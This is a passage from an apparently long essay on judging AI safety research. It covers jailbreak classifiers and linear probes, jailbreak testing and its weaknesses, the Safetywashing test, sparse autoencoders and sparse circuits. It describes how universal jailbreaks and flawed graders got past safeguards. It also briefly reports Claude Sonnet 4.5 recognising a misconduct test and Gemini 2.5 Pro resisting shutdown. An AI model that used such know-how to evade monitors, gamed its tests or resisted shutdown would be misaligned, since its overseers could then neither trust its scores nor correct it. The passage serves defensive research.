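Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports, which compares 0.05% with an older figure of 0.38%. The 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where the classifiers added about 19 refusals, an increase Anthropic said was not statistically significant. In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, or from 730 to about 500 per million legitimate requests. Two of the intermediate versions refused even fewer.

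The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks. Attackers succeeded once in 198,000 attempts, less than a third of their success rate against the rebuilt 2025 design. But if the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final version had at most one of the 14 successes. The three newer designs together had 8 successes in 993,000 attempts, and the chance of so good a result would be about 4% if they were as easy to break as the 2025 design. These calculations treat attempts as independent and the tests as equally hard, although the researchers changed the questions, the rewards and the main model along the way.

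### How the later version cut its cost

Cunningham and colleagues had found attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. They concluded that a classifier needed to see both, so they first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. Under the knowledge standard, this diagnosis counts as a small advance, and it predicted which change would help. The new design appeared harder to break, but it cost 50% more.

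They recovered the cost by checking in two stages. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a better, more expensive one. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The cost per conversation is

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the fraction of conversations passed on. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the first cost about a third of a unit and passed on about 10%, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Savings also came from newer classifier models and more efficient software, and altogether the cost fell by a factor of 5.4.

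In the final version, the researchers replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. It computes

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute h anyway to write its answer, so the only extra work is one multiplication and addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

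The first stage therefore takes almost no compute, and in a month of trials on real traffic it passed on only 5.5% of conversations. The formula gives a total of about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the reduction the researchers report. Reading activations accounts for a factor of about 8 in the overall reduction of more than 40. It also saves time, since the probe runs while the main model writes and only the conversations it passes on need a further check.

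The probe was trained on conversations labelled as a whole, but two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe towards a 50% estimate during the shared opening. The researchers gave most weight to the tokens where the probe gave the highest probability of harm, so that it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens to stop one odd word from blocking an answer. Each change helped, and using both worked best.

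The probe also improved detection. For conversations that reach the second stage, the final score combines the probe's score and the external classifier's in almost equal parts. On a fixed collection of about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, this combination missed fewer attacks than either did alone. A second check is more useful when it fails in different cases from the first, and the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

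### The research behind the saving

Probes began as a tool for understanding networks. In *Understanding Intermediate Layers using Linear Classifier Probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed training a simple classifier on the activations at each layer of a network, separately from the network. They used it to measure how easily each layer's activations could be sorted into the right classes, and found that this became easier in deeper layers. The finding would have counted as progress immediately under the knowledge standard, because it was a new, measurable fact about how networks process information, and other researchers could check it on other networks. Under the engineering standard it would have counted for almost nothing, because the probes left the network's error rate and cost unchanged.

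The other half of the saving comes from a first stage that uses little compute, an idea with a more practical history. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 used such a stage to quickly discard most parts of an image when searching it for objects. Their idea would have done well under the engineering standard from the start.

It is hard to say how much of the saving in computation depended on the interpretability research. An engineer might have thought of reusing the main model's computations simply because they had already been done. In an intermediate study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reused them in another way, by retraining a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier. This method does not rely on a simple weighted sum being able to pick out harmful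 content. The retrained layer detected slightly more harmful content than a separate classifier that used a quarter as much computation as the main model. In their illustrative figures, the retrained layer used about 4% as much computation as the main model, and a probe about 0.1%. On this evidence, engineering alone might have achieved much of the saving, and probes made the remaining computation negligible.

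A probe that works shows that activations contain information related to harm, but not whether the main model uses that information when it refuses a request. Researchers could investigate this by altering the activations. The answer matters to interpretability researchers, though not to a company that only wants a cheap filter. Some of these researchers have turned to more elaborate tools such as sparse autoencoders, which they compare with simple probes.

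### What the scores leave out

The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers choose their own and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are not independent in practice, and an attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it. The rule of three doesn't bound this risk, because attackers look for inputs the test missed.

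Test results also depend on who does the testing. Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public in February 2025. The classifiers held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In a paid testing programme, 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system of 2026 produced no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the programme found some, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that its tests of safeguards against biological misuse at OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. It has worked with developers to fix such weaknesses, so the tests have also improved the systems.

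Flaws in the grading method can also make a score wrong. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to compare each answer with a checklist of harmful details. They found that the most successful testers of the prototype had mainly exploited the checklist, getting high marks for answers that were much less useful than they appeared. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the testers were paid according to a measure that then stopped tracking real danger. Another report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the team discovered an implementation error that let the main model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm. The classifier had worked, so the repair had to be made in the system around it, but a user could still have received a dangerous answer.

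Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because an attack that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues partly justify the goal with a simplified model in which a dangerous project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This supports their choice for attackers who need help with every step, but Willison's objection holds for someone who already knows nine of the steps and needs only one answer.

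Cunningham and colleagues also tested their designs on different versions of Claude. They argue that this hardly affects the comparison, because resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the final version, because its probe depends on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A new model would need a newly trained probe, and the result of 1 in 198,000 would not necessarily hold for it. In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be easier to defeat when attackers target them directly. The later testing partly addresses that concern, but only for one model and one set of testers.

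The scores also don't explain individual errors. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and the 2025 version's extra refusals were more noticeable in questions about chemistry. An average over all traffic hides this. Suppose 1 request in 200 concerns chemistry or biology, and nearly all wrong refusals fall on these requests. With an overall rate of 0.05%, scientists and students in those fields would have about 1 in 10 of their requests wrongly refused. Developers could measure the refusal rate for each subject without understanding the probe, but they would need to know what the probe responds to in order to predict which subject will cause trouble next.

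### Whether a better score is progress in safety research

Better safety scores can also come from general ability, and in *Safetywashing* Richard Ren and colleagues propose a way to check for this. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. After rescaling each test so that its scores had an average of 0 and equal spread, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most:

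capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12).

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by safety score and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation. It runs from 1, for identical rankings, through 0 to −1, for opposite ones. If no models tie, the formula is

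ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

An invented example with five models shows how it works.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness score | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.1 | 35% | 70% |
| B | −1.2 | 48% | 55% |
| C | 0.4 | 44% | 80% |
| D | 1.5 | 61% | 50% |
| E | 2.4 | 70% | 60% |

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped. Each is one rank out, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For attacks resisted, the ranks, numbered from lowest to highest, are 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3. The differences are 3, 0, 2, 3 and 2, so Σd² = 26 and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Greater ability is an obvious explanation if the next model scores higher on truthfulness, but a less likely one if it resists more attacks.

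Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. These are some of their results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
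| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | resists attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

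A benchmark meant to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can end up measuring ability. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score adds a calibration term to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being better calibrated.

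Jailbreak resistance passes the test, since more capable models in the sample were, if anything, slightly easier to break. The coefficients are imprecise because the sample has only 26 models, and a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.1. There is more direct evidence for the classifiers, because Sharma and colleagues attacked the same main model with and without them, so that model's ability cannot explain the fall from 86% to 4.4%.

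### Objections to the correlation test

A high correlation doesn't show that greater ability caused the safety gain. The companies that spend the most on ability may also spend the most on safety training, so the scores would rise together even if safety training caused the entire gain. The correlations with the amount of computing used in training have the same weakness.

If every leading company adopted good classifiers, the most capable systems would also become the hardest to jailbreak. Jailbreak resistance would then correlate with ability and start to look like a by-product of it. Ren and colleagues accept that correlations change over time and recommend rechecking them as training methods change. They note that some older robustness benchmarks may once have measured something distinct from ability but no longer do.

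A third objection is that the test is a weak guide to importance. Doctors and lawyers benefit from a more truthful model whatever made it truthful. Ren and colleagues' advice is mainly about where to spend effort. They would have safety researchers leave problems that scale will probably solve and work on those that will remain. A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either, since a model that knows nothing scores well on the WMDP test of dangerous knowledge.

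Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing methods on one model, or by checking that the model's ability has not changed, as Anthropic did when Claude searched for ways to raise scores on alignment benchmarks. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to ignore these precautions once a benchmark becomes popular, so it is better to design one on which ability alone cannot raise scores. A company deciding whether to install a filter, however, needs the comparison on one model.

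Later tests support the view that a model's general ability explains little of its resistance to jailbreaks, though they showed a slight positive trend where *Safetywashing* had found negative ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, which draws on his team's tests of safeguards with most of the leading AI companies, Davies found that general ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance, a correlation of about 0.31. He attributes the large improvements to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, and adds that every system remains vulnerable. His team's tests used different models and attackers from those in *Safetywashing*, so the difference in trend may mean little. It could also be an early sign that more capable models are getting better safeguards.

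The classifiers are themselves language models, so general progress in AI can improve them. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same rate of wrong refusals. The external classifier in the final 2026 system is based on Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas the rebuilt 2025 design used the older Haiku 3.5 to check requests. Some of the apparent gain in resistance may therefore come from a better underlying model. Anthropic could measure how much by rebuilding the 2025 design with Haiku 4.5 and giving both systems to the same testers.

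## Sparse autoencoders and the dispute over interpretability research

The linear probe in Anthropic's filter tests for one property, and researchers had to train it on examples of that property. Many interpretability researchers wanted a more general tool that would break a model's activations down into the concepts the model uses, without anyone having to name those concepts first. Their main candidate was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, but in 2025 several teams compared them with simple probes and found that the probes usually did better. Researchers now disagree about whether to judge interpretability by what it lets people do with today's models or by how completely it explains those models.

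### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the network harder to understand. One suspected cause is superposition, in which each concept is represented by a pattern across many numbers and the patterns overlap, so the network can represent more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to recover these patterns.

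The first half of an SAE, the encoder, converts a list of activations x into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero:

z = f(Wₑx + bₑ).

Here Wₑ is a table of weights, bₑ is a list of constants, and f sets low values to zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the entries that remain:

x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

Each entry of z gives the strength of one component, and the matching column of W_d gives that component's pattern of activations. SAEs for a medium-sized language model may have anywhere from 16,000 to a million components. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

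loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, in which λ sets how much the penalty grows with each additional component used. Some designs penalise the total size of the entries instead of how many are nonzero.

In an invented example, x has only two numbers, 2.0 and 2.1. The SAE has one component that affects only the first number, one that affects only the second, and one that raises both equally. The two separate components together rebuild x exactly. The shared one alone gives 2.05 and 2.05, an error of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. If λ is 0.1, the separate components have a loss of 0.2 and the shared one has a loss of 0.105, so training favours the shared one. If λ is 0.001, the losses are 0.002 and 0.006, so training favours the separate ones. The best description of the same activations therefore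 depends on the penalty λ, which the researchers choose. The loss doesn't measure whether a person can understand the components, so researchers have to look at the text that activates each one and work out what it might represent.

### Why better reconstruction counted as progress

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check an SAE's components against one. Researchers instead measured the reconstruction error and counted the active components. They considered one SAE better than another if it had a lower error with the same number of active components. A low error suggested that the SAE had missed little, and having few active components gave a person less to read.

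This score can get worse while the components become easier to interpret. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SAEs in which some components were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often made no sense to a reader. The usual penalty does not discourage this because it depends only on the average frequency. Two components that are each active on 5% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one active on 10% and one that is never active. The researchers added a term based on the square of each frequency, which comes to 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 for the first pair and 0.10² = 0.01 for the second.

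The new penalty removed most of the overactive components. Reconstruction became slightly worse at the same level of sparsity, but interpretability stayed the same or improved. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model explain each component from examples and then use the explanation to predict the component's response to new text. They gave more weight to components that were active more often. Without that weighting, an SAE could score well if most of its components responded to particular pairs of words, which are easy to explain, even if a few unreadable components did most of the reconstruction.

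*Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a 2026 study of seven audio models, found a similar gap with sparse transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict one layer's activations from another's. The best transcoder accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the next layer. But how well transcoders predicted a layer correlated only weakly (0.12) with how selectively their components each responded to a single class of sound.

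### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues also wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's idea of what is interpretable. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, SAEs should already let people do something new. They chose the task of recognising prompts with harmful intent, much as a jailbreak filter does, and expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe weighs every activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE components should have to rely on the concepts that matter, such as danger or violence.

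The researchers used activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The training set contained 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. For the main test, they used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the probes' training set.

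The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and at least 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE component could separate even the training examples. With about 20 components, an SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

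The SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048, so the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 20 instead of at most 1 in 1,000. Even when the average reconstruction error is small, it can contain much of the information that a particular task needs.

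For somebody choosing a filter, this result is enough to pick the linear probe, which also needs less compute. Under the knowledge standard, the failed prediction is informative but hard to interpret. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done badly. The SAEs may also have missed some of the concepts, or learned the accidental differences as readily as the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes, and they became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe.

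### A comparison across 113 datasets

One task might have suited SAEs badly, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They looked for conditions in which ordinary probes struggle, because they expected readable components to help there.

They also guarded against trying many methods and reporting only the best. They imagined a practitioner who chooses among five standard methods by picking the one that does best on validation data, which is kept separate from the final test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the final test scores improved.

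| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | the practitioner chose them for 14 of 113 datasets; the average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | from 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Unbalanced data | from 5% to 95% "yes" answers | no average improvement |
| Wrong labels | up to half the labels flipped at random | no average improvement |
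| Changed inputs | 8 datasets with translated or otherwise altered prompts | often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe.

In one of the eight altered datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". One SAE component did this in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The component responded most strongly to the English words and not at all to the French ones, so it did not represent living rooms in general. Reading the examples that activated it in English would not have revealed this.

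Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues think the comparison may have been unfair. When they let SAE probes use the whole prompt, while ordinary probes used only its last token, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the ordinary methods a good way to use the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%.

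They then tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of new designs had brought no clear gain on these tasks, although the tests could have missed a small one.

This study and Google DeepMind's are not fully independent, because they share two authors and rely mainly on the same Google model and the same family of SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their core results on a Meta model with different SAEs. They acknowledge that how well an SAE works as a probe is only an indirect measure of its value. Based on this and similar evidence, Google DeepMind's team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one tool among many.

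### What SAEs helped researchers find

Both groups found SAEs more useful for noticing things they had not thought to look for. In an early version of the harmful-intent study, one of the SAE components that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks. This led Smith and colleagues to realise that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences from the data, which probably made the linear probe better too. The final comparison did not count the SAEs' part in any such improvement.

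Kantamneni and colleagues examined a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE component seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences for which its output differed from the label really were ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. In another dataset, a component that responded to punctuation led them to discover that text written by ChatGPT usually ended with a full stop, while human text more often ended with a space.

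In both cases, the researchers later got the same result from an ordinary probe. For example, they exposed the punctuation problem by running the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. This weakens the case for SAEs, but by then the researchers knew what they were looking for. A fairer test would give the same flawed dataset to two groups, only one of which had SAEs, and compare how many flaws they found and how quickly. Auditing games, in which investigators search for a flaw that somebody else has planted in a model, come close to this.

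### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team drew broader conclusions in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to discover the algorithms that a neural network carries out. It had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but this was no longer its main goal. The team thought it had learned little from its early work on SAEs because nobody could say what a given reconstruction error implied about an SAE's usefulness, except that a perfect reconstruction, which nobody expected, would have been excellent.

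The team recommends starting with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a proxy task that researchers can attempt today. Success on the proxy task should make them believe they are closer to the goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and developing something more elaborate only if these fail. In the team's examples, a steering vector made from one pair of prompts did better than SAEs at making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested, and reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown.

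Researchers may also explore out of curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks. At the end, they should look for a task that tests what they think they have learned, and move on if they can't find one. The team recommends this because researchers easily fool themselves without regular feedback, and because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years.

The team argues that a proxy task can test understanding without being a practical application. Its examples include discovering a goal that others have hidden in a model and predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. The team also cites its own claim that one direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. If the claim is correct, removing that direction will stop the model from refusing, which researchers can check.

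The knowledge standard requires these same tests of prediction and intervention, so taking the pragmatic position does not mean judging research by engineering alone. The two differ in which knowledge counts. The team values an explanation if it explains something that matters for safety, or if finding it demonstrates a method that will work on something that does. The team would give little credit to a correct account of an unimportant part of a small model.

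The team itself warns that proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements of intent, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review, calls this the one risk that affects the whole proposal. The team plans to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

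*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a stronger criticism, that a field cannot pursue both understanding and measured performance because the pursuit of performance will crowd out understanding. Its example is tools that use a language model to describe activations in words. The paper argues that these tools serve neither aim, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the language model can invent thoughts that the monitored model never had.

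The history of SAEs supports only part of this criticism. The reconstruction score did distract researchers from what they wanted, but they discovered the problem by testing SAEs on tasks. The criticism applies better to the time limit. A good explanation may take a year to produce any number, so researchers who review their projects every two weeks will tend to favor a more accurate probe, which can produce a better number in that time. The team concedes that undirected research may yield the most important insights and wants some of the field to pursue it, but thinks that too many interpretability researchers already do. Jack Lindsey, whose small team at Anthropic takes a similar approach, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help while he is still exploring.

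### The case for trying to understand everything

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal in a personal essay. He first argues that the same behaviour often fits several explanations, especially if a model might be hiding its intentions. He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives the programmer a little information, from which they may form a mistaken picture of the program. A debugger shows the program's internal state, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong.

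His second argument is that developers who know why a safety method works can better judge which changes in future models might break it. They may therefore get a warning before it fails, which they wouldn't get if they knew only that it works. The lessons of the Comet carried over to other cabins because the same physics applied to their metal. Gao's argument depends on neural networks sharing something comparable, such as mechanisms that recur from one model to the next, and nobody yet knows how common these are.

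Gao also wants good feedback, so he disagrees with Google DeepMind's team mainly about what to measure. He would test, for example, whether researchers can replace a component's real activations with ones predicted from a written explanation without making the model worse. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use easier tests and count it as progress when a method passes a harder one. He thinks teams have too little incentive to adopt harder tests, because their results may then look no better than last year's. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

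In the comments, a sceptic objected that people cannot fully understand AI models, because the models absorb so much detail about the world that no person can hold it all in mind. A more modest goal, that a person could answer any particular question about a model given enough time, runs into the same difficulty. To be certain that a model will never reveal a password, for example, the person would have to rule out every structure in the model that might reveal it.

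Researchers could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter thought even this was hard, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network may compensate when researchers disable one part, hiding what that part did. The commenter also asked why anyone would still call such a goal ambitious. This is a good objection to the word "full", but it doesn't refute most of Gao's case, because developers can still learn from a partial explanation that a method is about to fail. The commenter supported most of the research Gao described and thought much of it more likely to apply to very different future systems.

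According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda also thinks the most ambitious version of this research is probably dead. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more hopeful. It argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out that people design the rules of training, not the behaviour that results. Building a network therefore helps people understand it less than building an ordinary machine would.

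### Circuits small enough to read

The most direct evidence for Gao's approach comes from models trained to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

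The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, which are individual neurons and similar small units, and edges, which are the non-zero weights that connect them. A pruning program switched off as many nodes as it could while the model still gave the correct answer a probability of about 86% on average. It switched off each node by fixing its activation at its average value over the training data.

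The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether the mark is single or double. At the end of the text, an attention head, which moves information between tokens, finds the opening mark and copies its type.

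A circuit is faithful if it describes the computation the full model uses, rather than a different one that gives the same answers. To test this, Gao and colleagues switched off everything outside a circuit and found that the model still performed the task, so the circuit was sufficient. Switching off only the circuit made performance fall sharply, so it was also necessary.

They also used a circuit to predict mistakes. The correct way to close a Python list depends on whether the list is inside another one. The circuit for this task estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a made-up example, the model classifies a list as nested if more than 15% of the tokens are opening brackets. Two brackets in 10 tokens make 20%, so the model answers correctly. If the list grows to 40 tokens, two brackets make only 5%, and the model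 wrongly classifies the list as flat. A stray bracket in an earlier comment can cause the opposite mistake.

The researchers found both mistakes in the sparse model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence under the knowledge standard, because an explanation of one network led to a surprising prediction that also held for networks of another kind. It also gives Gao some of the evidence he needs that mechanisms recur, though only for one task in small models.

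The sparse models do badly by the engineering standard. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. They also explained only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in a comment on Gao's forum announcement how the approach could scale, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

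Gao and colleagues have begun applying the method to ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

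### Whether a small circuit describes the model

Pruning a model to the smallest circuit that still gives good answers may produce a circuit that the full model does not use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than those of a dense model. The circuits also looked easy to understand, but Drori found several signs that they misdescribed the models.

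In one test, the pruning program had to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, which was to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and a sentence about a girl with "when". It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes, but the program should not have been able to find any small circuit for a behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

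Some nodes also functioned differently after pruning. In one circuit, a node detected questions, but in the full model it did not distinguish them from other sentences. In another, an attention head attended equally to every word, but in the full model it had attended back to the name. That circuit still worked because it had kept only signals that were strong on names.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. During pruning, the two names always belonged to people of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The full model got 89% of sentences right when the sexes differed and 81% when they were the same. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs met the target. Many of the resulting circuits relied on this shortcut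 and got every same-sex sentence wrong, so anyone who read them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

Drori had made the problem worse by trying to get smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues fixed unused nodes at their average activation, but Drori set them to zero because this reduced circuit size. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, even though it led to larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Circuit size therefore has the same weakness as reconstruction error. It is easy to measure and reasonable to reduce, but researchers who optimise it alone can end up with a neat explanation of something the model doesn't do.

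Drori points out that these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They also leave Gao and colleagues' account of nested lists largely intact, because the predicted mistakes appeared in the full, unpruned model. The claim that circuits are 16 times smaller is less secure, because the difference in size could shrink or disappear with a pruning method that required faithfulness.

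Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their test was imperfect and that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, researchers swap a model's activations for ones from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, and check that performance holds up. A commenter on Drori's results suggested letting an adversary choose the worst combination of other nodes to switch on, since a faithful circuit should keep working whichever ones are on. The adversary would need some restrictions, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

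Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits and reports that researchers can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse language models, far more than in a dense one. This supports sparse training with evidence that does not depend on small circuits alone. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, found that sparse image models had about 2.5 times fewer edges in their circuits but were not consistently easier to interpret. However, Zhang removed weights from models that were already trained, and sparsity may help more when it is imposed from the start of training.

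Tools for tracing circuits in full-size dense models also have faithfulness problems. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested one such tool on a toy model with known workings. The tool could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers. Someone using it to study a model's reasoning could conclude that the model had responded directly to the prompt when it had worked through intermediate steps.

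Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers could save computing power by using bridges to study only a narrow range of a dense model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and that the results might support a safety case. Such a project could also meet Google DeepMind's requirements for a proxy task. Researchers could use the circuit to predict which new prompts would make the dense model deceive someone, then compare its predictions with those of a linear probe.

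## Misleading test scores in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Researchers sometimes have to explain a model's behaviour before they can tell what its test score means. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on a test for misconduct, partly because it recognised the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did very badly on a test of whether it would accept being shut down, largely because its instructions conflicted. Both scores were misleading, as the Comet's fatigue result had been. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers call it verbalised when the model mentions the test in its answer or written reasoning.

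### A perfect score for Claude Sonnet 4.5

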